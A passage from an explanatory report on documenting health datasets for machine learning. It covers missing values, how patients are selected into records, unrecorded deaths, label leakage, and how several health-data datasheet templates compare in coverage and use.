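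Another objection is that clinicians may react to the model. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* describes a possible feedback loop in which people change their decisions about measuring because they know that measuring affects the prediction. In the invented hospital, ordering a lactate test raises a patient's predicted risk from 2% to 20% before anyone draws blood. A doctor who noticed this might order fewer tests to avoid alarms, or more tests to get a patient attention.

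The most direct evidence on whether measurement patterns still help prediction at other hospitals comes from Pike (2026), *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. Pike trained two models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. The first model used the measured values and how they changed. The second also used how often and when staff took measurements. For 21,682 later patients at the same hospital, the extra information raised the AUC from 0.870 to 0.876. For 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in eICU, an American intensive-care database, the AUC went from 0.819 to 0.818. When Pike gave each of these hospitals equal weight, the second model had a worse log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

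Pike's results also suggest a remedy, which is to train on data from many hospitals. Models trained on the eICU hospitals did benefit from the extra information, both at eICU hospitals outside their training data and at the Boston hospital. This was still true when Pike cut the eICU training data to 7,762 patients. A model trained on many different measuring habits may learn which patterns hold widely, which it can't learn from one hospital's data. All of these differences were small because the models had hundreds of other inputs. The collapse in the invented case happened because the model had nothing else to rely on.

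Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that ignoring the measurement process makes models less transferable. Their model learns to predict the patient's survival, when the next laboratory tests will come, and which will be missing. They trained it on MIMIC-III patients admitted on weekdays and tested it on those admitted at weekends, where it did better than models that ignored the process. But weekday and weekend patients share a hospital, laboratory and protocols, so this is a much milder change than moving to another hospital. The result is compatible with Pike's, and neither supports a general rule for or against using the blanks.

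A model's developer therefore has to judge whether the hospitals that will use the model order tests the same way as the hospital that supplied the training data. The developer can't judge this without a description of how that hospital ordered tests.

### Why one missingness rate misleads

The usual summary of missingness is a percentage for each field:

missingness rate = blank entries / entries that staff could have filled

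The denominator of a missingness rate leaves out structural blanks, which need a separate count. It also depends on what counts as an entry, so the rate can't be interpreted unless that unit is stated. For example, if a patient has three lactate results during 48 hours in intensive care, each in a different hour, lactate is 0% missing in a table with one row per stay and 94% missing in a table with one row per hour.

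Even a well-defined rate can hide large differences between groups of patients. In the invented hospital, lactate is missing for 800 of 1,000 patients, or 80%. Suppose it is missing for 15 of the 150 patients in intensive care and 785 of the 850 on ordinary wards. The rates are then 10% and 92%, so the overall 80% describes neither group. A researcher could safely use these data to study lactate in intensive care, but the few results from the wards would come from unusual patients.

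The rate of missing values can also differ between hospitals. In the table of immunological tests in the German transplant registry, the centre that did the testing was the second-best predictor of which fields were blank, after the type of test. Some variables are missing for everyone at a site, and *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, asks researchers to say whether they considered filling these in and how. The rate can also change suddenly when a hospital adopts a new protocol or machine, and it can vary between patient groups. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* notes that seriously ill patients tend to have fuller records and people with poor access to care sparser ones.

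Combining results from several hospitals can also make a method look better than it is. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted death using records from 82 eICU hospitals in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. Their method should include the true outcome in its answer for 90% of patients, and they adjusted it separately for patients with and without a chosen measurement. In the worse of these two groups, the adjustment brought one model 1.9 percentage points closer to the 90% target when all test hospitals were combined, but only about 0.5 points closer when each hospital was measured separately. The combined improvement was larger mainly because rates above 90% at some hospitals offset rates below 90% at others.

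### When somebody fills the blanks

Many models can't handle blanks, so researchers often replace them with estimates, which is called imputation. The simplest methods use the average of the known values or the patient's own last value. When Digitale and colleagues deleted values to test imputation methods, carrying the last value forward came closest to the deleted values and generally gave the best predictions. The test may have favoured this method because they had already filled many of the original gaps from neighbouring values. Carrying values forward also suits intensive care, where staff measure often, better than a clinic that sees patients once a year.

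More elaborate methods predict each missing value from the rest of the record. But they learn from patients who have the value, and *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) explains that these patients can differ systematically from those without it. If the 200 patients with lactate results have a high median of 3.2 mmol/L, filling the other 800 blanks with 3.2 would make a mostly well group look ill.

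Imputation does the most harm when a dataset's maker fills in missing values before release and doesn't mark them. Users then can't undo the imputation, try another method or see which patients had the test. According to *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, if users know which values are missing, a change in the pattern of blanks between hospitals is a familiar statistical problem with established solutions. Without the marks, those solutions don't apply directly.

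*A machine learning-based risk prediction model for early preterm birth* documents its imputation well. About 49% of the values for cholesterol and related markers were missing. The researchers filled them in with medians from the training data and reused the same medians in testing, so no information leaked from the test patients. They also explained that they left out missingness indicators because the model was meant to work from routinely available values. By contrast, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new data, most existing models come without instructions for handling a value that is missing when a doctor uses them.

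### What to record about blanks

For each important field, a datasheet should state what a blank can mean, who decides whether to take the measurement, and how the missingness rate varies. It should also state how the file marks a blank and whether anyone has filled in values. An invented entry for lactate in the 40,000 hospital stays from the earlier pneumonia example, all from one hospital with two campuses:

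| Group | Stays | No lactate result |
|---|---|---|
| All stays | 40,000 | 80% |
| North campus | 25,000 | 76% |
| South campus | 15,000 | 88% |
| 2013–2015 | 20,000 | 88% |
| 2016–2018 | 20,000 | 73% |
| With time in intensive care | 4,000 | 12% |
| Ordinary wards only | 36,000 | 88% |
| Patients under 65 | 18,000 | 84% |
| Patients 65 and over | 22,000 | 77% |
| With the pneumonia label | 2,400 | 41% |
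| Without the label | 37,600 | 83% |

- Unit: "We count a stay as blank if it has no lactate result between admission and discharge."
- Reasons: "Of the 32,160 stays without a result, 30,900 have no order. In 610, a doctor ordered the test but nobody took a sample. In 450, the laboratory received a sample but our system has no result. We could not explain the other 200. We cannot see tests done at other hospitals."
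- Who decides: "Doctors order lactate when they suspect sepsis or poor circulation, often from signs that are not in the data. Treat the blanks as missing not at random. Since March 2016, the emergency department at the north campus has measured lactate in every patient with a fever and low blood pressure."
- Structural blanks: "Ordinary wards have no field for ventilator settings. We mark these cells 'not applicable' and leave them out of the missingness rates."
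- Removed values: "De-identification removed no lactate results."
- Coding and imputation: "A blank is an empty cell, never 0 or −1. We filled in no values."
- Warning: "Whether a patient has a lactate result predicts death in our data. A model that uses this may fail at a hospital with different ordering habits, or at ours if the protocol changes."

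## Which patients and events never enter the record?

Counting empty fields measures missing data only for people who have a row in the file. Someone who stays at home with pneumonia has no row, and a patient who dies at home a month after discharge may have no further entries. A hospital could answer the generic datasheet's question about sampling with "No. The file contains every stay," which is correct about stays but leaves out the people living nearby who were never admitted.

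### Six filters between a population and a file

Take an invented county with 50,000 adults in the north, where the hospital is, and 50,000 in the poorer south, which is closer to a different hospital. This is what happens to the adults who develop pneumonia in one year:

| Step | North | South | South's share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall ill | 1,000 | 1,500 | 60% |
| Seek care | 900 | 900 | 50% |
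| Reach this hospital | 720 | 360 | 33% |
| Have a chest X-ray | 648 | 288 | 31% |
| Get the diagnosis | 540 | 216 | 29% |
| Meet the dataset's rule (a visit here in the previous year) | 486 | 144 | 23% |

Southerners are one and a half times as likely as northerners to get pneumonia (3% against 2%). But anyone who divided the cases in the dataset by the number of residents would get 0.29% for the south and 0.97% for the north, and wrongly conclude that southerners had less than a third of northerners' risk. This could happen even if the file had no blank fields.

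People who drop out in the first steps are absent from the data, but those who drop out later can be mislabeled. Of the 1,080 patients with pneumonia who reach the hospital, 324 leave without a diagnosis. Those who meet the dataset's inclusion rule are recorded as not having pneumonia. This happens to up to 25% of the northern patients who reach the hospital with pneumonia and up to 40% of the southern ones.

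### Who comes to this hospital

*Implementation of rural provider-to-provider telehealth in country Western Australia* reports that its data on a remote advice service leave out people who did not go to a health facility, went to one run by another organisation, or saw a local clinician who did not refer them.

Hospitals also choose which patients they treat. In *Factors affecting general practitioners' referrals of patients to hip and knee arthroplasty*, Norwegian doctors said in focus groups that some hospitals decline the sickest patients, so the doctors send those patients elsewhere. If these opinions are right, a selective hospital's data would make joint replacement look safer than it is.

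*A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025) raises the same concern about MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single Boston teaching hospital. Barlas cites hospital-ranking data in which low-income and uninsured patients are less well represented there than at other hospitals.

### Care at other institutions

Patients who do reach a hospital often get much of their care elsewhere. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, measured how much of that care is missing from the records of a Florida research network. They compared the records with claims to Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, over one year per patient:

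score = (outpatient visits in records / outpatient visits in claims + hospital stays in records / hospital stays in claims) / 2

The score averages the share of a patient's visits on record and the share of their hospital stays on record. If a patient had only visits or only stays, the score is that one share. A patient with 2 of 10 visits and their only hospital stay on record scores 60%, the average of 20% and 100%, although the records contain only 3 of 11 contacts.

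The average score was 20%, and 91.9% of patients scored below 50%. Both figures would be worse if Lee and colleagues had included patients who scored zero. The gaps made patients look healthier than they were. The records alone understated the Charlson index, a summary of serious illnesses, by an average of 2.24 points among patients who scored under 10%, compared with 0.34 points among those who scored at least 80%.

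The problem also occurs outside the United States. An older Taiwanese study, *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data*, compared a hospital's records with national insurance claims for people taking diabetes drugs. In the six months before their first recorded prescription, 3% had a diabetes diagnosis in the hospital's records, compared with 68% in the claims.

One remedy is to keep only patients whose records are fairly complete, which Lee and colleagues define as scoring at least 30%. They warn that this can exclude some groups. By their counts, the cutoff would reduce the Hispanic share of the Florida patients from 26% to 19%.

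Most researchers have no claims data to compare their records with, so Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients had fairly complete records. It wrongly rejected 60% of Hispanic patients with such records, compared with 35% of non-Hispanic white patients. A correction narrowed the gap, to 46% and 50%, but partly by making the model worse for white patients.

### Illness that nobody tested for or diagnosed

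Underdiagnosis is hard to measure from hospital data because doctors choose whom to test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using UK Biobank, a research study that took blood from every participant at enrolment. It looked for diagnoses and treatments in the medical records of 186,449 participants.

| Blood result in the range for | No record of the condition at enrolment | Of those, recorded within five years | Cases missed by training on recorded diagnoses |
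|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

For the last column, Jeong and colleagues used models to choose which 10% of the people without a recorded diagnosis to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than models trained on blood test results.

These figures overstate lasting disease because a single blood result is not a diagnosis. Among participants who had a result in the anaemia range and still had no record of anaemia when researchers retested them a few years later, only 26% were still in that range.

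Anaemia entered the record within five years more often for the most deprived participants than for the least deprived (by 11 percentage points), and more often for non-white than for white participants (by 14 points). Many people would not expect these differences, and Jeong and colleagues could not explain them. A dataset's maker therefore can't assume which groups are underdiagnosed.

For diabetes, training the model on the blood results raised the share of non-white cases it found from 32% to 89%. But to find them, it selected 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetes range.

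Testing rates can also differ between groups with similar symptoms. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched emergency visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, White patients had a blood culture in 10.3% of visits and Black patients in 9.5%. White patients had a troponin test, which checks for heart damage, in 17.2% of visits and Black patients in 19.3%. These gaps are small, but developers often label untested patients as negative, which makes a difference in testing look like a difference in disease.

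Such labels seem to harm a model more when it can distinguish the groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment that relabelled 25% of one group's positive training images as negative. Accuracy did not fall significantly when group membership was hard to predict from the images (an AUC below 0.9). When membership was easy to predict, accuracy fell more for the underdiagnosed group.

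If two unrelated conditions each make a scan more likely, they can appear linked in a dataset limited to patients who had a scan. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* reports evidence of this bias in real records, in research on obesity, diabetes and torn shoulder tendons.

### The dataset's own rules

The last filter is the only one the dataset's maker fully controls, so it should be the easiest to document. Yet MIMIC-IV leaves out everyone on "a known list of individuals requiring enhanced protection", and Barlas points out that it is unclear who qualifies.

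Asking for consent also affects which patients a dataset includes. In *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent*, general-practice patients who agreed to research use of their data were older than the comparison group and had more chronic conditions.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* shows how to report such effects. The researchers compared their 657 patients with the 72,579 people who used the emergency department in the same period. Age and sex were similar, but the hospital admitted 15.5% of the study's patients and 12.3% of the wider group. The researchers suggest that the difference arose because of which nurses volunteered and because recording was easier at calmer times.

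### Deaths after discharge

Events can also go unrecorded after a patient enters the data. Statisticians call a patient's follow-up censored if it ends before the event of interest has happened. The patient was alive at the last contact, and what happened later is unknown.

Suppose 100 patients leave hospital. Four die in the first six months, and 40 others then lose contact with the hospital. Of the remaining 56, six die in the second six months. Counting the 40 as alive gives a one-year death rate of 10%. The standard method counts them only while the hospital can observe them:

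chance of surviving the year = (96 / 100) × (50 / 56) ≈ 0.86

That gives a death rate of 14%, but it assumes that the 40 had the same risk in the second half of the year as the patients who stayed in contact. If some of them lost contact because they died, the assumption fails. If 12 of the 40 died, the true rate would be 22%.

Hospital records often omit patients' deaths. *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record* compared hospital records with the Massachusetts death registry for 3,638 patients who had died. The hospital records lacked the death for 25.6% of patients with a primary care doctor in the system and 42.9% of those without one. *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* reports that even among seriously ill patients who regularly visited primary care clinics, 19% of those who had died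 were not marked as dead about a year and a half later.

Adding a second source helps, but no single source is complete. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region*, studied 904,581 patients known to two Texas health systems. Together, the two systems and a federal death file listed 19,691 deaths, but only 209 (1.06%) appeared in all three. The federal file alone supplied 20.17%.

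Some of those deaths may be errors. For 8.48% of the deaths in the federal file, the patient had a recorded visit more than a year after supposedly dying, possibly because two people's records were wrongly matched. Wang and colleagues had no definitive list of deaths, so they couldn't tell how many each source missed.

MIMIC-IV can miss deaths even in the first year after discharge. According to the documentation for MIMIC's *patients table*, death dates come from the hospital's own system and the Massachusetts registry. A patient who moved to Florida and died there within the year could therefore look like a survivor.

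### Where race, ethnicity and sex come from

To check whether a model works equally well for different groups, a researcher has to know who belongs to each group. Patients may report this themselves on a form, a clerk may guess it from a name or appearance, or the hospital may copy it from an old registration entry. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, cite research in which about a quarter of the records in two large American databases had an uninformative entry for race or ethnicity, such as "Unknown".

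Entries that look informative can be wrong. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) asked parents about the race of 4,333 children. The record matched the answer exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) surveyed the families of 561 children in Kansas City. The records identified only 35% of the children with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

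Recording patients in the wrong group can hide unequal performance. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in group A and 30% in group B, and the two groups have the same number of cases. If the hospital records a quarter of each group as belonging to the other, the model will appear to miss 15% in A and 25% in B, which halves the apparent gap. Cowden and colleagues warn that such errors can also make a gap appear where none exists.

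A failed fairness test can be hard to interpret when patients may have been recorded in the wrong group. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models and its impact* describes models that predicted readmission after bowel cancer surgery. They passed a fairness test comparing Black patients with White patients and failed it only for patients recorded as "Other", some of whom may have been misclassified.

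The documentation of sex has similar problems. The MIMIC documentation defines the "gender" column as the patient's "genotypical sex", which normally takes a genetic test to establish. Elsewhere, the dataset's creators call the same field administrative gender, which is more plausible for data from hospital registration.

### When the source gives away the answer

If the sick and healthy cases in a dataset come from different hospitals or devices, a model can learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, checked six public mammography datasets for this problem. They trained simple models on information that should reveal nothing about cancer, such as the width and height of each image, and treated an AUC of 0.60 or more as a reason to stop and investigate.

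In KAU-BCMD, a Saudi dataset, image size alone separated normal mammograms from suspicious ones with an AUC of 1.0000 in the researchers' own copy and 0.979 in a public one. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal image. Toufah and colleagues think separate export or cropping procedures could explain this, but they did not observe how the files were made.

Resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels did not solve the problem. A model given only four measures of sharpness and contrast still reached 0.847 on the public copy, probably because shrinking alters large images differently from small ones.

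The Chinese dataset CMMD has two documented parts, D1 and D2. In D1, 50.9% of the breasts have cancer, compared with 98.4% in D2. Labelling every breast in D2 as cancer and every breast in D1 as benign, without looking at any images, correctly identifies 753 of 1,316 cancers (57.2%) and 544 of 556 benign cases (97.8%). The AUC of a yes/no rule is the average of these two rates, here 0.775.

Using only D1 seemed to fix this, since it passed the checks on image size and texture. But those checks didn't rule out other clues to the diagnosis. Toufah and colleagues then found that the serial numbers in the patient identifiers predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.9926, because the list contains long runs of the same diagnosis. A model given only images has no access to those numbers, and the researchers didn't test whether anything in the images varies with them.

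CBIS-DDSM, an American dataset, was borderline. Image size gave an average AUC of 0.654 over repeated splits, but less than 0.60 on the official splits for the dataset's two parts. The other three datasets passed, though Toufah and colleagues ran only one or two checks on each.

### Is it fair to expect a representative dataset?

It is reasonable to ask a hospital to describe whom its dataset covers, but not to require that the dataset represent everyone. Every dataset comes from particular places and years, so it will always leave someone out, and a hospital held to perfect coverage could never release anything.

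Users can often adjust for a dataset's limits, but only if they know about them. If a survey provided the true number of pneumonia cases in each half of the invented county, a researcher could count each southern case in the file about ten times and each northern case about twice, so that the totals match the population. This works only if the 144 southern patients in the file resemble the 1,356 who are missing. If the recorded patients are unusually ill, the weights will magnify the error. Weighting also can't represent a group with nobody in the file.

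Tsalidis and colleagues take a similar view of race data, and want developers of medical AI to disclose the quality of the race data they use. But disclosing a dataset's quality doesn't guarantee that researchers will use it sensibly. Barlas argues that MIMIC-IV suits only a narrow set of purposes, but that researchers may use it for others because few datasets of its size exist.

### What to record about selection

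A datasheet should describe the catchment (the population the hospital serves), how patients reach the hospital, and the inclusion rules, with the number left after each. It should also cover follow-up, the source of the demographic fields, and whether cases with and without the label come from the same places. An invented entry for the 40,000 hospital stays with a pneumonia label:

| Inclusion rule | Stays removed | Stays left |
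|---|---|---|
| All stays, 2013–2018 | – | 52,000 |
| Patient aged 18 or over | 5,500 | 46,500 |
| Patient has not refused research use | 800 | 45,700 |
| Stay of at least 24 hours | 4,500 | 41,200 |
| Age and sex on record | 1,200 | 40,000 |

- Catchment: "We serve a county of 210,000 adults. The southern towns have 30% of the adults but only 14% of our stays, because another hospital is closer."
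- Referral route: "72% of stays began in our emergency department, 19% with a referral from a family doctor and 9% with a transfer. We send patients who need a transplant elsewhere."
- Effect of the rules: "The 24-hour rule removed 310 patients who died on their first day. Do not use these data to study early deaths."
- Care elsewhere: "We compared our records with insurance claims for 6,000 patients. On average, our records held 38% of a patient's visits in the year before the stay."
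- Follow-up: "We linked all patients to the state death registry for one year after their last discharge. We miss deaths in other states. We know about readmissions only to our own hospital."
- Race and ethnicity: "Patients chose their own entry for 61% of stays, and staff entered it for 24%. It is unknown for 15%. A column gives the source."
- Source of cases: "The label applies to 1,650 of 25,000 stays at the north campus (6.6%) and 750 of 15,000 at the south campus (5.0%). Both campuses use the same record system. A model given only the campus and the order of the patient numbers reached an AUC of 0.54."

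## Do the templates written for health data close the gaps, and are they used?

Since 2022, researchers have published at least six documentation templates for health data. Together they cover most of what a generic datasheet leaves out, but no single template covers everything, and few include when each value became known. A template also cannot ensure that the answers are true or useful. For example, one of the six comes with a demonstration dataset that passed every check, although its makers rated the agreement between readers as "poor" on 27 of the 89 labelled scans.

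### Questions drawn from interviews

*Healthsheet*, the oldest of the six, extends the generic datasheet with questions about health data. A team of ten at Google Research drafted the questions from the literature, then interviewed 21 people who worked with such data, including seven with clinical and six with machine-learning expertise. The team recruited by email and then by referral, so the group probably leans towards its own contacts. The interviewees complained most about scattered or unclear documentation, subjective labels and unexplained inclusion criteria. For example, they wanted to know whether a dataset defines a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, and which patients a particular hospital unit receives, which is insider knowledge that most users lack.

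The questions on labels are the most thorough of the additions. For labels that people made, they cover the number of readers, their background and instructions, how well they agreed, how the makers handled disagreement, and whether the release contains every reading or only a summary. For proxy labels, they cover the definition and the tables it draws on. Another question is whether healthy and diseased patients' data come from different devices. Answering it might have exposed the problem with the Saudi mammograms, where image size alone revealed the diagnosis.

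*Healthsheet* leaves other gaps. It keeps the generic question about missing information, which excludes information removed on purpose. It has a question about measures to prevent re-identification, but none about the remaining risk or about when a value or label became known. The question about inclusion criteria applies only to clinical studies, so a hospital that releases routine records can skip it. A separate question does cover records that the dataset's makers excluded during preparation.

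To test the form, the team filled it in for MIMIC-III, MSOAC (clinical-trial data on multiple sclerosis) and Floodlight (smartphone tests for people with multiple sclerosis). They had created none of these datasets, so they searched websites, code repositories, papers and news articles for answers. For MIMIC-III, they could not find the inclusion criteria, the recording devices or the backgrounds of the dataset's creators. They left the whole labelling section blank because MIMIC-III "does not come with labels". That is formally correct, but many researchers turn its diagnosis codes into labels, so the dataset's users most needed answers to the questions on proxy labels.

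Under records excluded from MIMIC-III, the form instead gives the exclusion rules of a study of MIMIC-IV patients who had come off a ventilator. A reader could conclude that MIMIC-III leaves out everyone under 18 and everyone who was never on a ventilator. This error supports the team's recommendation that a dataset's owners verify every entry.

### Recommendations chosen by vote

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham, England. The project used the Delphi method, in which organisers send a draft to a group of experts, collect votes and comments, then revise and resend the draft until the group agrees.

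The first online round had 194 voters from 25 countries. The second had 106, and the third, on a single late proposal, had 71. Voters rated each item on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". An item was dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold. The selection took place at a two-day meeting in June 2023, where 26 people discussed and reworded the items. An item needed 70% of the votes to stay. Three items were removed, leaving 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them.

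The final choice therefore depended more on 26 people than on 194, although the larger group's comments shaped the wording. A Delphi vote measures what informed people consider worth reporting, but it can't establish that reporting it leads to better or fairer models.

The recommendations are strongest on who is in the data. Dataset makers should list missing groups and explain why they are missing, report the share of entries marked "unknown" or "other", and describe how missing values differ between groups. The recommendations also identify proxy labels as a likely source of bias. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past healthcare costs to estimate how much care patients needed. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because the health system had historically spent too little on them. If a datasheet states that need was estimated from cost, a developer has at least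 a chance to notice the problem.

The recommendations are less thorough on labels made by people. They cover who decided which labels to include and how the makers generated them, but no item covers agreement between readers or a rule for settling disputes. Alderman and colleagues sensibly recommend that makers say openly when they can't supply some information, and that users treat its absence as a limitation of the dataset.

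### Checklists that software can run

*Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)* (Zargari Marandi, Frahm and Milojevic, 2025) combines an adapted version of the generic questionnaire with a 24-item checklist for cleaning medical tables. A program can check the first 15 items. The score is the number of items done divided by the number done or not done, so a table with 5 items done and 19 not done scores 5/24.

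Most items concern format, such as placing the patient number in the first column. Under one item, which improves on the generic form, the table should mark a test as "not tested" if doctors considered it unnecessary. But another item requires the same entry for every missing value. A maker can satisfy both only by not counting "not tested" as missing, which the checklist doesn't explain.

Some of the cleaning could also remove the patients a clinical user cares about most. The checklist gives credit for removing extreme values "that do not reflect normal conditions" and for merging rare categories. It also requires every number to fall within the range given in the data dictionary. The sample dictionary gives creatinine a range of 0 to 1.5 mg/dL, which would exclude a patient with failing kidneys and a creatinine of 4. Dataset makers can set wider ranges, but someone who copied the sample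 and deleted whatever failed the check would improve the score by removing the sickest patients.

The sample dictionary includes a column for the typical error of each measurement, which few datasheets have. For example, it lists ±5 mmHg for blood pressure, which helps a user judge whether a small difference between two patients could be measurement error.

*VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026), the most automated template, is for annotated medical images. It defines a folder structure and 21 rules that a program checks in seconds. The full profile uses all 21, while a basic profile omits the five on quality documents and on training and test splits. Each annotation needs its own small file recording who made it, when and with what tool, but the minimum is only the annotator's name or code and either a date or a tool.

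Muthu and Shalen write openly that the rules enforce documentation of quality, not quality itself. Their demonstration dataset shows the difference. It has 100 chest CT scans from LIDC-IDRI, an older collection in which four radiologists outlined lung nodules. To measure how well two outlines match, they use the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × volume both readers marked / (volume A marked + volume B marked)

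Dice scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The average was 0.78, and 27 of the 89 labelled scans fell below 0.75, the threshold for "poor". Each scan's reader is listed in the file only as a radiologist panel, because LIDC-IDRI had anonymized its readers. The dataset passed all 21 rules.

The final outlines include every point that at least 50% of the readers marked, which Muthu and Shalen call a majority vote. When only two radiologists marked a nodule, one of them is enough to reach 50%, so the "consensus" outline may include everything that either of them drew. The other 11 scans have no outlines because only one reader marked a nodule in them. They remain in the training and test splits, where a developer could easily mistake them for scans without nodules.

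Muthu and Shalen reply that their format makes such weaknesses visible, which is true for anyone who opens the files. But they also propose that buyers use a pass as an objective criterion for accepting a dataset, and a buyer who relied on "21/21" would have no reason to open them.

### A full score for empty answers

TeMLM, a template published by Imanov and colleagues in January 2026, has the most demanding fields for clinical text. For residual risk, it covers what counts as identifying, the de-identification method, how people checked a sample of notes, how many identifiers the dataset's makers expect to have missed, and who may have access. It also covers adjudication, missingness by site and period, and the time windows in a label's definition.

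Imanov and colleagues measure how complete a set of documents is with this formula:

completeness = mandatory fields filled / all mandatory fields

They recommend 100% before release. A field counts as filled if it has any value and a version stamp, so these four invented answers would score 4/4:

| Mandatory field | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy threat model | "Standard" | It describes no attacker. |
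| Adjudication | "Not applicable" | Two doctors disagreed on 160 cases. |
| Label definition | "ICD codes" | It leaves out which codes and which hospital stay. |
| Split strategy | "By patient" | It is false. The maker split the notes at random. |

Imanov and colleagues anticipate this problem, which they call "transparency theater". They want makers to publish a list of missing fields with the score, since one gap can matter more than several others combined. They also want a log of every processing step, with a digital fingerprint of each file. Software could then catch the false answer about the split by comparing patient numbers in the training and test sets. The other three false answers would be much harder to catch, since a fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed, and the file may have been wrong from the start.

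The template's worked example uses Technetium-I, a set of 498,000 clinical notes that a program generated from templates, so it is not a test on patient data. The makers know where every identifier is because the program inserted them, whereas no hospital knows this about its real notes. Imanov and colleagues label the results as illustrative and describe the model scores as realistic placeholders that a real evaluation should replace.

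A completeness check would count two of the paper's tables as filled, even though they define the same placeholder rates differently. The rates measure leakage between splits as the share of notes that are near-duplicates, and are 6.20%, 1.50%, 0.60% and 0.20% at four levels of similarity. One table gives them as shares of the training notes, and the other as shares of the test notes. A rate of 6.20% would be about 21,600 of the 348,600 training notes, but only about 4,600 of the 74,700 test notes.

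### What each template covers

The table compares the templates on what generic datasheets handle poorly. It covers only the checklist for DAIMS, and only the fields the paper gives as examples for TeMLM.

| Matter | *Healthsheet* | STANDING Together | DAIMS checklist | TeMLM | VIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Measures taken, but no estimate | Measures taken, and any formal risk assessment | No names, addresses or identity numbers | Assumed attacker, checks on a sample, expected misses | No rule |
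| Alteration by de-identification | Whether and how the makers processed the data | Every change, with reason and method | No item | Method and version | A field for the method |
| Adjudication | Readers, agreement, handling of disputes | How the makers generated the labels | No item | Instructions, dispute rule, agreement | Reader and reviewer for each label; an agreement file in the full profile |
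| Coded labels | Definition and source tables | Proxy labels flagged as a risk | Standard terms, such as ICD | Coding system, definition, plan to test alternatives | No rule |
| Timing | Collection period, changes over time | Changes in patients, practice and devices | Date format | Time windows of the label, check for leakage | Date of the annotation, or the tool |
| Missingness | The generic question | Amount, causes, differences between groups | "Not tested" marked | Rates by site and period; structural and incidental blanks | No rule |
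| Absent patients | Exclusions, language, access for disabled people | Missing groups and reasons | No item | Inclusion rules, population covered | A list of participants, but nothing on who is missing |

Several empty cells are reasonable. VIDS is for annotated images, so it has little need for rules about billing codes or blood tests. A hospital with both images and records could combine VIDS with STANDING Together.

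Timing is the largest gap the templates share. Most of the questions about timing concern slow changes, such as a new scanner or an ageing population. None of the *Healthsheet* questions, the 18 documentation items from Alderman and colleagues or the VIDS rules covers when a laboratory result or diagnosis became available to a model.

The published chest X-ray dataset whose makers copied one set of labels across years of images is a good test of these templates. Under *Healthsheet*, the makers could have named the table and said they derived the labels from ICD codes without revealing the fault. STANDING Together would have led them to flag the codes as a proxy. TeMLM's field for the label's time window comes closest to exposing the fault, because the makers would have had to work out which admission each label came from.

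### How well makers document their data

*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of actual practice, covering 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023. In these competitions, organisers release a dataset, and teams compete to build the most accurate model for it. (The paper gives the number of competitions as 249 in one place and 241 in another.) Two of 30 screeners independently examined the public documents for each competition, and a senior screener resolved their differences.

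| Information | Tasks that did not report it |
|---|---|
| Agreement between or within readers | 74% |
| Criteria for selecting cases | 49% |
| Scanner or other device | 43% |
| Study population | 41% |
| De-identification | 40% |
| Readers' level of expertise | 27% (or unclear) |

Only 19% of tasks had an adequate description of how the organisers split the data. The splits matter especially in competitions, since later researchers often reuse the datasets as benchmarks. If one patient's scans are in both the training and test sets, the error affects every later comparison.

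A missing report doesn't prove that the organisers skipped a step. Many may have removed names from scans without mentioning it, and Reinke and colleagues could check only public documents, some of them outdated. The 40% for de-identification may include tasks that didn't need it, whereas the 35% with no information on ethics approval is a share of only the tasks that required approval. The figures stop in 2023 and cover only imaging competitions, so they are not estimates for hospital records.

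In the second, much smaller audit, Muthu and Shalen scored four well-known image collections made by other people on 22 points that correspond to their own standard, the VIDS format. Information that existed only in an accompanying paper earned half a point.

| Dataset | Overall score | Provenance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI (chest CT) | 27% | 1.0 |
| BraTS (brain MRI) | 39% | 0.5 |
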